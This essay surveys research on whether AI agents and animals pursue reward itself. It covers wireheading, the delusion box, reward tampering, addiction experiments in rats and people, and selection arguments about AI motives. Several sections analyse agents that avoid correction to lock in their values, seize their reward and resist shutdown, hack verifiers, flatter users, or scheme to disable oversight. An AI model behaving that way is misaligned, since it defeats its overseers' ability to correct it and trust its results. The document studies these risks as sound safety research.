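Both formulas add up reward over all later times t. Sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and Θₜ is the setting of the reward function at that time. The first planner scores each future state by the reward function it will have then, while the second uses the one it has now.

Suppose the trash robot has a dial that sets its reward per can, and the dial is at 1. Turning it to 1,000 takes as long as binning one can. If the robot has time left to bin 100 cans, the first planner can earn 100 by leaving the dial alone or 99,000 by turning it. The second planner understands the dial just as well, but it scores every future can at 1, so turning the dial would lower its total from 100 to 99.

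Everitt and colleagues illustrate the two planners with a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function at first mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past a user corrects this mistake. The agent can also change the reward for each kind of object by stepping on special tiles. The best plan for an agent that maximises future reward signals is to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding and then collect them all.

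How an agent that uses its present reward function behaves depends on whether it considers that the function may change. An agent that considers this avoids the user, because a corrected reward function would make it stop gathering rocks. It leaves the special tiles alone and collects rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its present reward function will control all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, receives the correction and ends up gathering diamonds.

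An agent that protects its present values can resist correction for the same reason it resists wireheading, which is a problem if its values are wrong. Byrnes is pleased that agents might avoid wireheading permanently but worries that they might lock in their values before their programmers have got them right. The forward-looking agent in the grid world locks in its preference for rocks in this way.

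Everitt and colleagues also needed several assumptions to show that these agents have no reason to tamper. They assumed that the reward function is private, so it affects the world only through what the agent does. If others could see the reward function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. They also assumed that rewards depend only on the state of the world. For the forward-looking agent, they assumed that the reward function contains no information about how the world works, because otherwise the agent might alter it to learn from the user's reaction.

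### Fooling the senses

A fixed reward function doesn't help if the agent can control the function's inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. They consider idealised agents based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans for reward over every computable environment it could be in. Because the reward is part of its observations, such an agent can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

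The agent doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box and r̄ the average reward it would expect without using it. Using the box is then worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most

P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1

The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1 / (2 − r̄). This threshold is 67% if ordinary work earns 0.5 and 91% if it earns 0.9. The agent may use the box at a lower P, because the calculation assumes that in a world without the box, it would earn the maximum by working and nothing by trying to use the box.

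An agent with a goal other than reward can also end up using the box. Ring and Orseau describe an agent that succeeds when its observations match a goal. It uses the box to create the right observations, because that can be quicker than achieving the goal. An agent that tries to predict its observations uses the box to give itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason not to keep using the box, because it can't learn anything about the outside world from it.

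This adds a condition to Turner's argument. A robot that wants the floor to look clean through its camera doesn't want reward, but a photograph of a clean floor taped over the lens would satisfy it. To resist the box, it has to care about the floor itself. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal for building such an agent, in which the reward function would score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observations. A robot that tapes a photograph over its lens still believes the floor is dirty, so it gains nothing.

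The proposal works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the agent also needs an accurate model of its environment, but argues that an agent without one would have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

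Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can change the agent's program. Under some simplifying assumptions, an optimal reward-maximiser with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can always give itself full reward, so it only has to stay intact. Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about a future AI with human-like motivation. If it planned to wirehead, it would realise that people might shut it down and repair it, so it might first try to take control of its surroundings.

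These results describe what a planner does with an option it already believes is available. Ring and Orseau assume that their agent has explored enough to give the delusion box a high enough probability for their argument, but planning doesn't guarantee that much exploration. Ring and Orseau also show that a survival-seeking agent can permanently stop trying an action once it thinks the action will temporarily delete its program, so it would never find out if the action later became harmless.

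### Which kind of planner are people?

Byrnes thinks brains, and AI systems that work like them, are closer to the planner that uses its present values. In his model, one part of the brain proposes a plan and other parts assess it using what they have learned so far. A person can know that cocaine would bring intense pleasure while these assessments remain neutral, and he thinks the assessments determine what the person does. He therefore rejects the common claim that an advanced AI of this kind would judge its plans by expected future reward.

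But reward keeps changing these assessments. Byrnes thinks an agent would wirehead if its assessments came to match the reward signal perfectly, so he hopes that learning never fully converges. He would soften Turner's claim that agents won't try to maximise reward to say that they "won't necessarily" do so, and would apply the argument to planners whose learning resembles that of humans.

A cognitive neuroscientist who has studied dopamine disagreed in a later online discussion, arguing that people do optimise for reward, but badly, because they imagine a few striking outcomes and add up the rewards very roughly. Someone who refuses a life of simulated pleasure may picture leaving their family so vividly that the thought outweighs all the pleasant experiences. He expects more rational people and more capable AI planners to pursue future reward more strictly.

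Both accounts can explain why someone refuses a drug, so we can't tell from a refusal alone which is right. They differ over what would happen if people could foresee the pleasure as vividly as the loss. Byrnes would expect people to still refuse if their present values opposed the drug, while the neuroscientist would expect more people to accept.

### An agent that asks what its reward means

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an agent that is unsure of its goal and treats reward as evidence about it. When a human rewards the trash robot for a clean floor, the robot can conclude that its goal is clean floors or that its goal is button presses. Every press so far has fitted both ideas, and no observation can refute the second, so the robot has a reason to take control of the button.

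The argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about its environment.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
- It has no strong bias towards the goal its designers intended.
- It can test the two possible goals against each other cheaply.
- It has so many possible actions that some way of taking over its reward probably exists.
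- It can beat less capable opponents, such as humans who try to stop it.

A planner can find such a test worthwhile even if it thinks the designers almost certainly wanted clean floors. Suppose the robot earns 100 presses a day by cleaning and would earn 1,000 by holding down the button, and it plans for 1,000 days. If clean floors are the goal, a day spent testing the button loses a day's cleaning, worth 100. If presses are the goal, switching to the button raises its total from 100,000 to 1,000,000. The test is worthwhile if the robot thinks the chance that presses are the goal is more than about 1 in 9,000. If it planned only one day ahead, that chance would have to be above 10%. Short-sighted planning is one of the remedies Cohen and colleagues discuss, though they have concerns about all of them.

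In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen argues that the probability of an existential catastrophe is over 35% and assigns credences to the argument's assumptions. One commenter replied with the example of a monk who may well realise that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and would change his goals, and who may refuse them for this reason.

The monk meets the first assumption, since he has thought of the possibility. But he has no wish to find out whether pleasure is his real goal, because he already has goals. Cohen and colleagues' argument is therefore persuasive for agents that keep using reward to work out what they should want. Turner replies that training need not produce such agents. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but he knows of no reason to think that real learning systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

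### Planners that develop inside simpler learners

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objects that Turner can't rule out reward-maximisers by limiting his argument to model-free policy gradients, because a policy gradient can train a network that itself learns and plans.

In his example, only one of two levers gives a reward. An engineer trains a simple network with a policy gradient until it always pulls the left lever, then stops training and swaps which lever gives the reward. The network keeps pulling the left one because it has only learned a habit. The engineer then trains a network with a memory, which receives its past rewards as an input, on many such swaps. When the reward is swapped again after training, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, although its parameters no longer change.

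Five failures in a row can be exactly the right point to switch levers. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and the network's initial estimate is a one in 1,000 chance that the levers have just swapped places. Each failure is four times as likely if they have swapped. After four failures, the odds of a swap are 256 to 999. After five, they are 1,024 to 999, so a swap is now more likely than not and it makes sense to switch. The network doesn't have to do this calculation explicitly, but training favours anything that behaves as if it did.

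This shows that we can infer little about what a training algorithm produces from how simple the algorithm is, but it doesn't show that the trained network would tamper with its reward. Unlike Turner's trash robot, the network receives its reward history as an input, and it has practised switching levers thousands of times. But if someone placed a reward button next to the levers, the network's training would not have taught it what the button does. It might generalise to the button or ignore it.

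Gwern also disagrees with Turner about AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go. It uses a neural network to estimate how good a position is and searches through possible continuations. Gwern argues that the search aims at reward, because enough searching replaces the network's estimates with the true results of games. As evidence, he points out that Go programs of this kind give up territory when they are ahead to make victory safer, because they are rewarded for winning and not for the margin. Turner replies that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from the network, which may have learned to value things that accompanied reward in the past.

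Gwern seems right about unlimited search, but real programs search for a limited time, and what they can find depends on their model. AlphaZero's model contains a board and the legal moves but not the computer that records who won, so it can't discover that it could change the record, however strongly it pursues victory. A reward-maximising planner becomes a wireheader only if its model includes the reward mechanism and a way to reach it.

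### A learning algorithm that looks for the drug

Leo Gao, another researcher who responded to Turner, separates the learning algorithm from the policy it trains. He agrees that policies usually care about things in the world, and argues that a policy can't care about reward as such, only about something physical, such as the computer memory that stores it. But when the computer is part of the world the agent acts in, the policies with the highest possible reward are those that overwrite that memory or interfere with the sensors. Gao therefore expects a sufficiently powerful learning algorithm to find them, regardless of what the current policy cares about.

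For people, Gao treats the brain's reward circuitry as the learning algorithm and the rest of the brain as the policy. The rest of the brain lets a person understand that electrodes could produce enormous reward. The reward circuitry is much less sophisticated and can't respond to this option until the electrodes are in place. People can therefore protect their values by keeping such rewards out of reach. In Gao's account, addiction happens when a person fails to foresee the consequences of an action, and the reward circuitry then changes what they want.

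One reader objected that even a strong algorithm can assign credit only for what the agent has done. If a program could have taken either of two branches, the update reflects only the branch it took. Gao answered that this assumes a weak algorithm, which makes small adjustments to the current policy based on its behaviour. A stronger one, he said, could have its own model of the world and choose which policies to try. He suggested imagining reward circuitry that could plan a little and subtly steer a person towards addictive things the rest of the brain had not yet recognised as addictive.

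Deciding never to try heroin would offer much less protection against an algorithm like that. The policy gradients discussed here sample actions from the current policy instead of planning in this way, so a policy that avoids the button also keeps the algorithm from learning about it. But agents that explore too little miss good solutions, so engineers often add rewards for visiting unfamiliar situations. An agent trained with these rewards might press the button just because it never had before.

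## What people and animals do when strong reward is within reach

Refusing a drug in advance only protects people who never try it. Many people have tried heroin or cocaine, and researchers have given many rats and mice a lever that delivers a drug or stimulates the brain directly. Most users and most animals don't end up organizing their lives around getting the drug, even though reinforcement should take over once they have received the reward a few times.

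### A lever connected to the brain

Electrical brain stimulation is the purest case, because the animal gets the reward without food, drink or drugs. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts how James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received stimulation through an electrode in its brain. He and Peter Milner then let the rat trigger the stimulation itself, and the rat worked energetically and persistently to get it. They published the discovery in 1954. Later researchers found that rats worked especially hard for stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus.

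Rats will choose this stimulation over food and water, according to *Dopamine and Beyond*. In a 1965 experiment, Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats a short daily session with two levers, one for food and one for stimulation. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the session on stimulation that they starved. These rats had tried both levers and knew what each did, so neither ignorance nor a lack of exploration can explain their choice. But they could eat only during the session, so stimulation took up time they needed for eating, whereas rats with food available all day could have had both.

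Stimulation also doesn't make animals full, as food does. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, trained mice to press a lever for pulses of light that activated their dopamine neurons, and the mice did not slow down as they do when they work for food. An animal that never gets full can press thousands of times even if each reward is not very large.

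Direct brain stimulation can overwhelm other rewards, but it doesn't do so reliably. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (McMurray, Conway and Roitman, 2017), rats chose between sugar pellets and brain stimulation at various frequencies. They either clearly preferred the sugar or showed no preference.

The human evidence consists of a few patients. From the 1950s onwards, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brains of people in New Orleans. One, a young man known as B-19, pressed a button to stimulate himself up to about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected it. Heath was trying to make him heterosexual, which nobody could ethically attempt today, and had no comparison group. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus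 to treat chronic pain and found the stimulation erotic. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes asked her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

These cases show that people can behave like the starving rats. We can infer very little from them about how many people would, since both patients were ill and doctors publish unusual cases. Many other patients have had electrodes implanted for pain or Parkinson's disease without behaving this way.

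### Wanting without liking

Berridge, whose work with Robinson separates "wanting" from "liking", doubts that B-19 was experiencing overwhelming pleasure. B-19 reported sexual arousal and an urge to keep pressing, but the published record contains little sign of intense pleasure. The woman who handed over her stimulator and then demanded it back also seems to have wanted something she didn't value on reflection.

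Berridge measures "liking" in animals by their facial expressions. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve unless somebody feeds them, yet they still lick their lips when they taste sugar. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat avidly by stimulating the hypothalamus with electrodes. The rats didn't lick their lips more at the taste of sugar, as they should have if the stimulation had made food more enjoyable.

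The measure is indirect, since rats without a working forebrain also make these faces, and we don't know what a rat feels. But a single scale of pleasure can't easily explain why the two effects diverge.

Compulsive use therefore doesn't prove enjoyment. A rat that presses a lever 1,000 times an hour has had its pressing reinforced, and the lever may trigger a strong urge, but the rat isn't necessarily enjoying itself. Addicts may not be reward-seekers at all. Someone who correctly predicts that the next dose will be disappointing and takes it anyway isn't seeking reward. Some addiction may therefore be closer to the trash robot's accidental habit of bumping into its button than to a plan for getting as much reward as possible.

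### How many users become dependent

*Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use* reports that, in a US survey of people aged 15 to 54, about 32% of those who had used tobacco had become dependent on it, as had about 15% of those who had used alcohol. In the same survey, the figure for heroin was about 23%. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues, 2010) cites estimates of 12% to 16% for cocaine. *Challenging the “Inoffensiveness” of Regular Cannabis Use* cites one in six or seven for cannabis in Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

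Most people who try these drugs, including heroin, don't become dependent, though heroin's rate of nearly one in four is high. The percentages include only people who have tried the drug, so people who never try it don't lower them.

The order of the drugs would also be odd if pleasure determined dependence. Few people would say that a cigarette feels better than heroin, but tobacco has the highest rate of dependence. Smoking is legal and cheap, and for a long time it was compatible with almost any job or friendship, so smokers rarely had to give up other rewards for it. A smoker also gets a small reward with each puff, perhaps 200 times a day, so the habit is reinforced many more times.

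How quickly a drug takes effect seems to matter too. *Neural circuit selective for fast but not slow dopamine increases* notes that people who smoke or inject drugs develop substance use disorders more often and more severely than people who swallow or snort them. We would expect this if delay makes it harder to learn which action led to a reward, though people willing to inject drugs may already differ from other users.

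A bigger problem with these surveys is that they count somebody who took cocaine twice at a party as a user. Most users may have escaped dependence only because they took so little. Cantin and colleagues consider this possibility and point to Lee Robins's survey of American soldiers who had used heroin regularly in Vietnam. Many had become physically dependent. About 90% of the soldiers stopped after they came home and stayed off it.

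Their exposure was heavy, so this is much better evidence that reinforcement by a strong drug can be overcome. The cause is less clear. Cantin and colleagues think that soldiers used heroin because they had nothing else to make the war bearable, and that ordinary life then offered other rewards. But heroin had also been cheap and easy to find in Vietnam, and the veterans had left behind the places and people they associated with it. Competing rewards, price and surroundings all changed at the same time when they went home.

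Surroundings can change how reinforcing a drug is. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* reviews experiments in which rats took more heroin, and worked harder for it, in their home cages than elsewhere. With cocaine, they took more and worked harder outside their home cages. The pleasure a drug yields seems to depend on where the user is, although Lorell's model treats it as a fixed quantity, Xw.

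### Animals that persist despite shocks

In 2004 Véronique Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues tested whether rats differ in vulnerability to addiction, as people seem to. They let rats take cocaine for about three months and then scored them on three signs of addiction, described in *Animal Models of Compulsive Eating Behavior*: whether a rat kept trying to get cocaine when a signal showed that none was available, how many responses it would make for a single dose, and whether it carried on when the drug came with a punishment. About 17% of the rats scored high on all three.

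Later experiments with the same approach produced similar figures:

| Experiment | Rats scored | High on all three signs |
|---|---|---|
| *Sign- and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior* | 45 | 5 (11%) |
| *[18F]-Fluorodeoxyglucose-Positron Emission Tomography in Rats with Prolonged Cocaine Self-Administration* | 43 | 8 (19%) |
| *Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer Responses Do Not Correlate With Addiction-Like Behavior* | 36 | 7 (19%) |

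Cantin and colleagues point out that the method partly guarantees the resemblance to human dependence rates. In the original scoring, a rat counted as high on a sign if it was in roughly the top third of the group, so no more than about a third of the rats could score high on all three signs, even if every rat were severely addicted. If the three signs were unrelated, about 4% would score high on all of them by chance (⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓). A result of 17% therefore shows that the signs tend to occur together in the same animals, but it isn't an estimate of how many rats become addicted.

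In the brain-scanning experiment in the table, the eight addiction-like rats had taken about as much cocaine over all of training as the eight rats chosen for comparison, which did not score high on any measure. How often the drug had rewarded the rats therefore does not fully explain the difference between the groups.

In experiments on mice, researchers avoid the cut-off problem by looking for natural groups in the data. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 35 mice could press a lever for cocaine in 12 daily five-hour sessions. The researchers then added a half-second foot shock at every third dose. Eight mice carried on as before, while the other 27 sharply reduced their intake. The two groups had taken cocaine at similar rates before the shocks and had been willing to work about equally hard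 for it.

The mice came from a line that the researchers had repeatedly bred back to a single inbred strain, so they were genetically much more alike than a group of people. The researchers found the difference in the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions. In all the mice they examined before any shocks, cocaine had strengthened the connections to one type of cell. During the shock sessions, mice that persisted also developed stronger connections to a second type, while mice that gave up lost the original strengthening. So the drug at first affected the mice in much the same way, and they diverged after the shocks began.

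Pascoli and colleagues found such a split in 2018 without using a drug. They let mice stimulate their own dopamine neurons with light, and only some continued when they risked a shock. Artificially strengthening the same connections made mice more compulsive, and weakening them made mice less so. This is good evidence that individual differences can arise after the reward signal, since the mice were switching on the signal itself. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* reports the same division into mice that persist and mice that give up. But there the two groups already behaved differently before the shocks began, so it isn't settled whether earlier use predicts persistence.

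Persistence under punishment depends on circumstances as well as on the individual. *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats* reports that it depends partly on the schedule on which rats earn their reward. In the same work, most male rats also kept working for food despite punishment, so persistence alone does not show addiction.

### Sweet water instead of cocaine

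In most of these experiments, an animal that doesn't press for the drug has nothing else to do. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues gave rats an alternative in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007). One lever delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats could sample each lever twice before making eight choices, ten minutes apart.

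The rats had no preference on the first day. By the second day, the 43 rats with two working levers reliably preferred saccharin, and in the end 94% did. They still chose cocaine on about 16% of trials. Counting the samples, they took only three doses a day, while rats with nothing else to choose take about 30 in the same time.

Lenoir and colleagues then raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, but the rats still preferred saccharin. Timing could also have explained the preference, because saccharin arrived in under two seconds and cocaine took about six to have a visible effect. *Cocaine Serves as a Peripheral Interoceptive Conditioned Stimulus* notes that a delay of one second can greatly weaken a reward's effect on learning. But when Lenoir and colleagues delayed saccharin by up to 18 seconds, the preference shrank only a little. Eleven other rats had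 access to cocaine for six hours a day over about three weeks. Their intake rose from 7 to 26 mg a day, but none of them preferred cocaine when given the choice.

These rats had tried both rewards and presumably had not considered the dangers of addiction, so the competing reward is the best explanation for their choice. This is a problem for theories in which dopamine alone determines what an animal learns to choose, including Redish's early model, because cocaine raises dopamine in the relevant region much more than sweet drinks do. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that the brain may adapt to the extra dopamine, that sweetness may act through more powerful opioid pathways, or that cocaine may be unpleasant as well as rewarding because it also activates the brain's stress systems.

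Saccharin has no calories, so rats that choose it over a drug aren't choosing something nourishing. Rats care about the taste itself. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes studies in which rats that could pump nutrients straight into their stomachs either didn't bother or earned only about 30% of their normal calories. A rat that drinks saccharin gets the reward that evolution attached to sugar without getting the sugar. This resembles specification gaming, so the rats in the experiment are choosing between two kinds of misdirected reward.

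### When the drug wins

Cantin and colleagues measured how strongly rats preferred sweet water to cocaine by requiring more lever presses for the water while keeping cocaine at two. Rats chose the two equally often when sweet water took about eight times as many presses as cocaine. At 16 times as many, 10 of the 11 rats that had preferred sweet water switched to cocaine. When the researchers diluted the saccharin to less than a hundredth of its usual strength, rats valued it about as much as cocaine.

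The same paper shows that how hard an animal works for a reward may not reflect how much it prefers that reward. In one test, each successive reward required three more presses than the last, and 29 rats were willing to make about twice as many presses for cocaine as for sweet water. But five of the 29 preferred cocaine when they had to choose. The explanation was that cocaine is a stimulant, so rats that had just taken several doses pressed more vigorously. With a ten-minute pause after each reward, they worked about equally hard for both.

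Cantin and colleagues reviewed five years of their experiments and found that 16 of 184 rats (8.7%) preferred cocaine to saccharin. The share stayed below 15% even among the heaviest past users. They kept three of the 16 hungry and offered them sugar instead of saccharin, and all three still chose cocaine. Unlike the three-sign method, this method could have shown that every rat was addicted, so it is better evidence that only a minority are vulnerable.

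Rats choosing between heroin and saccharin show a similar pattern. In *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice*, Kearns (2025) describes rats that chose heroin about 30% of the time when each reward required one press, and about 70% of the time when saccharin required 32. He compares these choices with what the rats took when only one reward was available, which was about 14 doses of heroin at one press each, 50 helpings of saccharin at one press, and 6 at 32 presses. Based on those amounts, heroin would make up 22% of the total when saccharin required one press (14 of 64) and 70% when it required 32 (14 of 20), close to the rats' actual choices. The rats may have been taking roughly as much of each reward as they would have taken anyway, without ranking one above the other, so the change may not be a reversal of preference.

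Withdrawal can also shift choices toward a drug. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* discusses opioid-dependent monkeys that chose opioids more often during withdrawal. An animal that first took a drug for pleasure can later take it for relief from withdrawal, which few alternatives provide.

Results from monkeys are generally more worrying for people than results from rats. Lenoir and colleagues acknowledge that most monkeys in earlier studies preferred high doses of cocaine to dry food, even when they lost a great deal of weight. Some of those studies required ten times as much work for the food as for the drug, and most offered food with little or no sweetness. But in one study with equal conditions, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a sugar pellet. Primates may be more susceptible to cocaine than rats are.

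### Company instead of drugs

Lorell's model sets a drug against a friend, and one group of experiments did nearly the same with rats. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats press one lever for a drug and another to open a door to a second rat. The rats chose the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine, according to the US National Institute on Drug Abuse's summary, *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019). The result held for both sexes, for different drugs and doses, and for rats with high addiction scores.

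Choosing company also affected later craving. The researchers compared rats that had given up methamphetamine for company with rats that had simply lost access to it. After 1, 15 and 45 days without the drug, they counted how often the rats pressed the drug lever in half an hour. On the first day, rats in both groups averaged between 15 and 25 presses. On day 15, those that had lost access averaged between 35 and 38, while those that had chosen company still averaged about 20.

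The preference weakened when the researchers delayed the social reward or punished the rat for choosing it. Lorell supposed that the drug has the faulty feedback, whereas here the researchers interfered with the feedback from company. The timing of a reward can therefore affect the choice, but the experiments provide no evidence that the brain is better wired for social rewards than for drugs. Other recent work suggests that the two kinds of reward have a lot in common. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, rats learned to stimulate the neurons that company had activated, much as Olds's rat worked for stimulation from its electrode.

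The result reverses with alcohol, which rats prefer to company. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* reports that when the two were available on alternate days, rats pressed about 34 times a session for alcohol and 8 times for company, regardless of how long each meeting lasted. Kearns describes another experiment in which rats chose alcohol over company about 80% of the time, and chose the two equally often only after the work required to get alcohol increased 24-fold.

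It is unclear why rats chose company over heroin but chose alcohol over company. The partners in the first alcohol experiment were cagemates, whom the rats could see at any time, so a visit may not have been worth much. But in Venniro's experiments it made no difference whether the rats lived with others. The alcohol experiment also used a different strain of rat, which may explain part of the difference.

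Social contact can encourage drug use instead of competing with it. In *Social Contact Reinforces Cocaine Self-Administration in Young Adult Male Rats*, each dose of cocaine also opened a door, which gave some rats access to another rat and others access to a black-and-white sock. Access to another rat reinforced cocaine use, but access to the sock did not. Other rewards protect people from drug use only when they are alternatives to it, and many people first take drugs with friends, so for them the two rewards come together.

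### Reward over a lifetime

Rats choose between rewards that are minutes apart, but people can consider how a drug will affect the rest of their lives. So someone who cared only about reward might refuse heroin because it would bring less reward in the long run.

Suppose the drug gives 30 units of pleasure on the first day but loses 1% of its effect each day, while the friend gives a steady 10. The drug gives less pleasure per day than the friend after about 110 days, and less in total after about nine months. A patient reward-seeker would choose the friend, but one with a discount factor of 0.99 a day would choose the drug, because it would value the drug at about 1,508 units and the friend at 1,000. These figures are invented, and they leave out illness, debt and prison, all of which make the drug worse.

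This explanation makes human restraint less reassuring. If people avoid drugs because drugs lose their effect with repeated use and ruin lives, they may simply be sensible reward-seekers. This reason for restraint also wouldn't apply to the trash robot, whose button keeps working equally well however often it is pressed.

People might still refuse a reward without these drawbacks. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined one in 1974. His "experience machine" would give people any experiences they like for the rest of their lives, and once inside they wouldn't know that the experiences weren't real. Nozick expected most people to decline and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel. In a survey Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84% of respondents said they would decline.

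But people also tend to prefer whatever situation they are already in. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had taken place inside such a machine, and that they could now leave it. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. If people cared only about reality, nearly all should have left. When he told them that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% chose to stay.

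So part of the resistance to Nozick's machine is a reluctance to change one's life, whatever that life is, and part is a dislike of the machine itself. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would enter the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences.

The surveys are still some evidence that people have motives other than reward, since about half of De Brigard's students were willing to give up a life they knew for a real one they knew nothing about. But they might have expected the real life to be pleasant, or just been curious. Answering a question about intense pleasure is also very different from feeling it, particularly if Byrnes is right that descriptions barely change the brain's learned assessments. Nobody in the surveys had tried the machine, whereas Lenoir's rats sampled cocaine every day before they turned it down.

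## Which motive reinforcement strengthens when several earn reward

When a rat can press one lever for cocaine and another for sweet water, its choice shows which it prefers. Motives are harder to tell apart because two of them can lead to the same action. Suppose a button press rewards a robot for throwing away trash. A robot that wants a clean floor and one that wants button presses will both throw away a can, and both will get the reward. Even with perfect credit assignment and reliable feedback, the reward doesn't favor one motive over the other. Which motive prevails may depend on how common each was when training began.

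### What selecting for reward selects

The selection argument goes from "training favours agents that get reward" to "training produces agents that aim at reward". Turner thinks this step is invalid, whether or not the conclusion is true. If robots get a button press for every can they bin and for nothing else, engineers who keep the robots with the most presses also keep the robots that bin the most cans. The same reasoning would then show that the robots aim at binned cans. The two conclusions predict different behaviour when a robot can reach the button, and the argument gives us no way to choose between them.

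In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a similar result about training language models. In the training they study, an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for code, gives a reward of 1 to answers that pass and 0 to answers that fail. Some answers, which they call hacks, pass without doing the task. A model that gives 60% correct answers and 10% hacks has the same average reward, 0.7, as one that gives 10% correct answers and 60% hacks.

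If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the training record looks the same no matter which passing answers are hacks. Moya and colleagues show that no monitor can then tell from the record alone whether any are hacks, and no correction based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. Developers need outside information, such as hand checks of some answers. The proof is about answers, but the same reasoning applies to motives. If two motives lead to the same actions throughout training, developers can't tell from the rewards which one the agent has.

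One of Turner's critics agreed that the selection argument isn't a theorem, but still thought it gave a strong reason to expect reward-seekers. In his view, two motives will rarely earn exactly the same reward, because people judge imperfectly and the button press will often not match whether the task was done. For example, if the person also presses the button when the robot has only pushed the trash under the sofa, a robot that wants presses will score a little higher than one that wants a clean floor.

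This seems right, and it limits Turner's reply. Selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward, but the floor may be clean in only 98% of the cases that earn reward. The reply then shows that reward-seeking has only a small advantage, not that it has none.

### Evolution as a counterexample

Turner's main example of a failed selection argument is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it didn't produce people whose main aim is to pass on their genes. So selecting for X does not always produce an agent that aims at X. One counterexample is enough to show this, but it is weak evidence about how likely AI systems are to seek reward.

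The critic thought the example was weaker than it looks. Many people have a fairly strong desire for children and grandchildren who do well, and he expected further selection to strengthen it. He also pointed out that our ancestors could hardly have had a motive aimed at genes, because they didn't know what a gene was. An AI system can understand what reward is during its training, so a motive aimed at reward may be available to a language model from the start.

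Another researcher defended the comparison by pointing out that a policy makes decisions from inputs such as text and video, which usually don't include the reward. He therefore expected something the policy can observe to be an easier goal to learn than reward, much as caring about children is easier to learn than caring about genes. The critic answered that people also care about their legacy after death, which they never observe.

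They disagreed more about when training would produce a reward-seeker than about whether it ever could. The defender accepted that policies might eventually converge on reward, but guessed that they would learn other goals first. The order in which motives appear therefore matters.

### Motives that are equally fit

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a way of predicting an AI system's motives from how its training selects them. They treat each motive, or "cognitive pattern", as a cause of its own survival or disappearance. A motive leads to actions during training, and some of the consequences of those actions bring reward. The reward strengthens the motive, which then has more influence on how the system behaves once people are using it. A motive is fit if its actions lead to this influence.

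Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a later essay from an AI safety organisation, describes three kinds of motive that can all be as fit as possible. A fitness-seeker wants the reward itself or something causally very close to it, such as a high score from the grader or being the system that the developers deploy. A schemer wants a more distant consequence, such as long-term power, and seeks reward because a system that scores badly won't be deployed. The third kind is a "kludge", a collection of narrower motives that together produce the same behaviour. For example, a chatbot might want to make code pass its tests and to flatter the user, without having any concept of reward.

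If all three do whatever earns the most reward in training, selection can't separate them, but they behave differently outside it. A system that wants long-term power might disable its oversight once it has the chance. A system that flatters users and tampers with tests out of habit is less likely to find new ways of getting power.

A motive to do what the developers intended can earn as much reward as other motives only if the intended behaviour earns the most reward. This condition usually fails when cheating earns more. Developers can try to restore it with inoculation prompting, in which they tell the system during training that it should cheat. A system motivated to follow instructions can then cheat too, and earn as much reward as it would with another motive.

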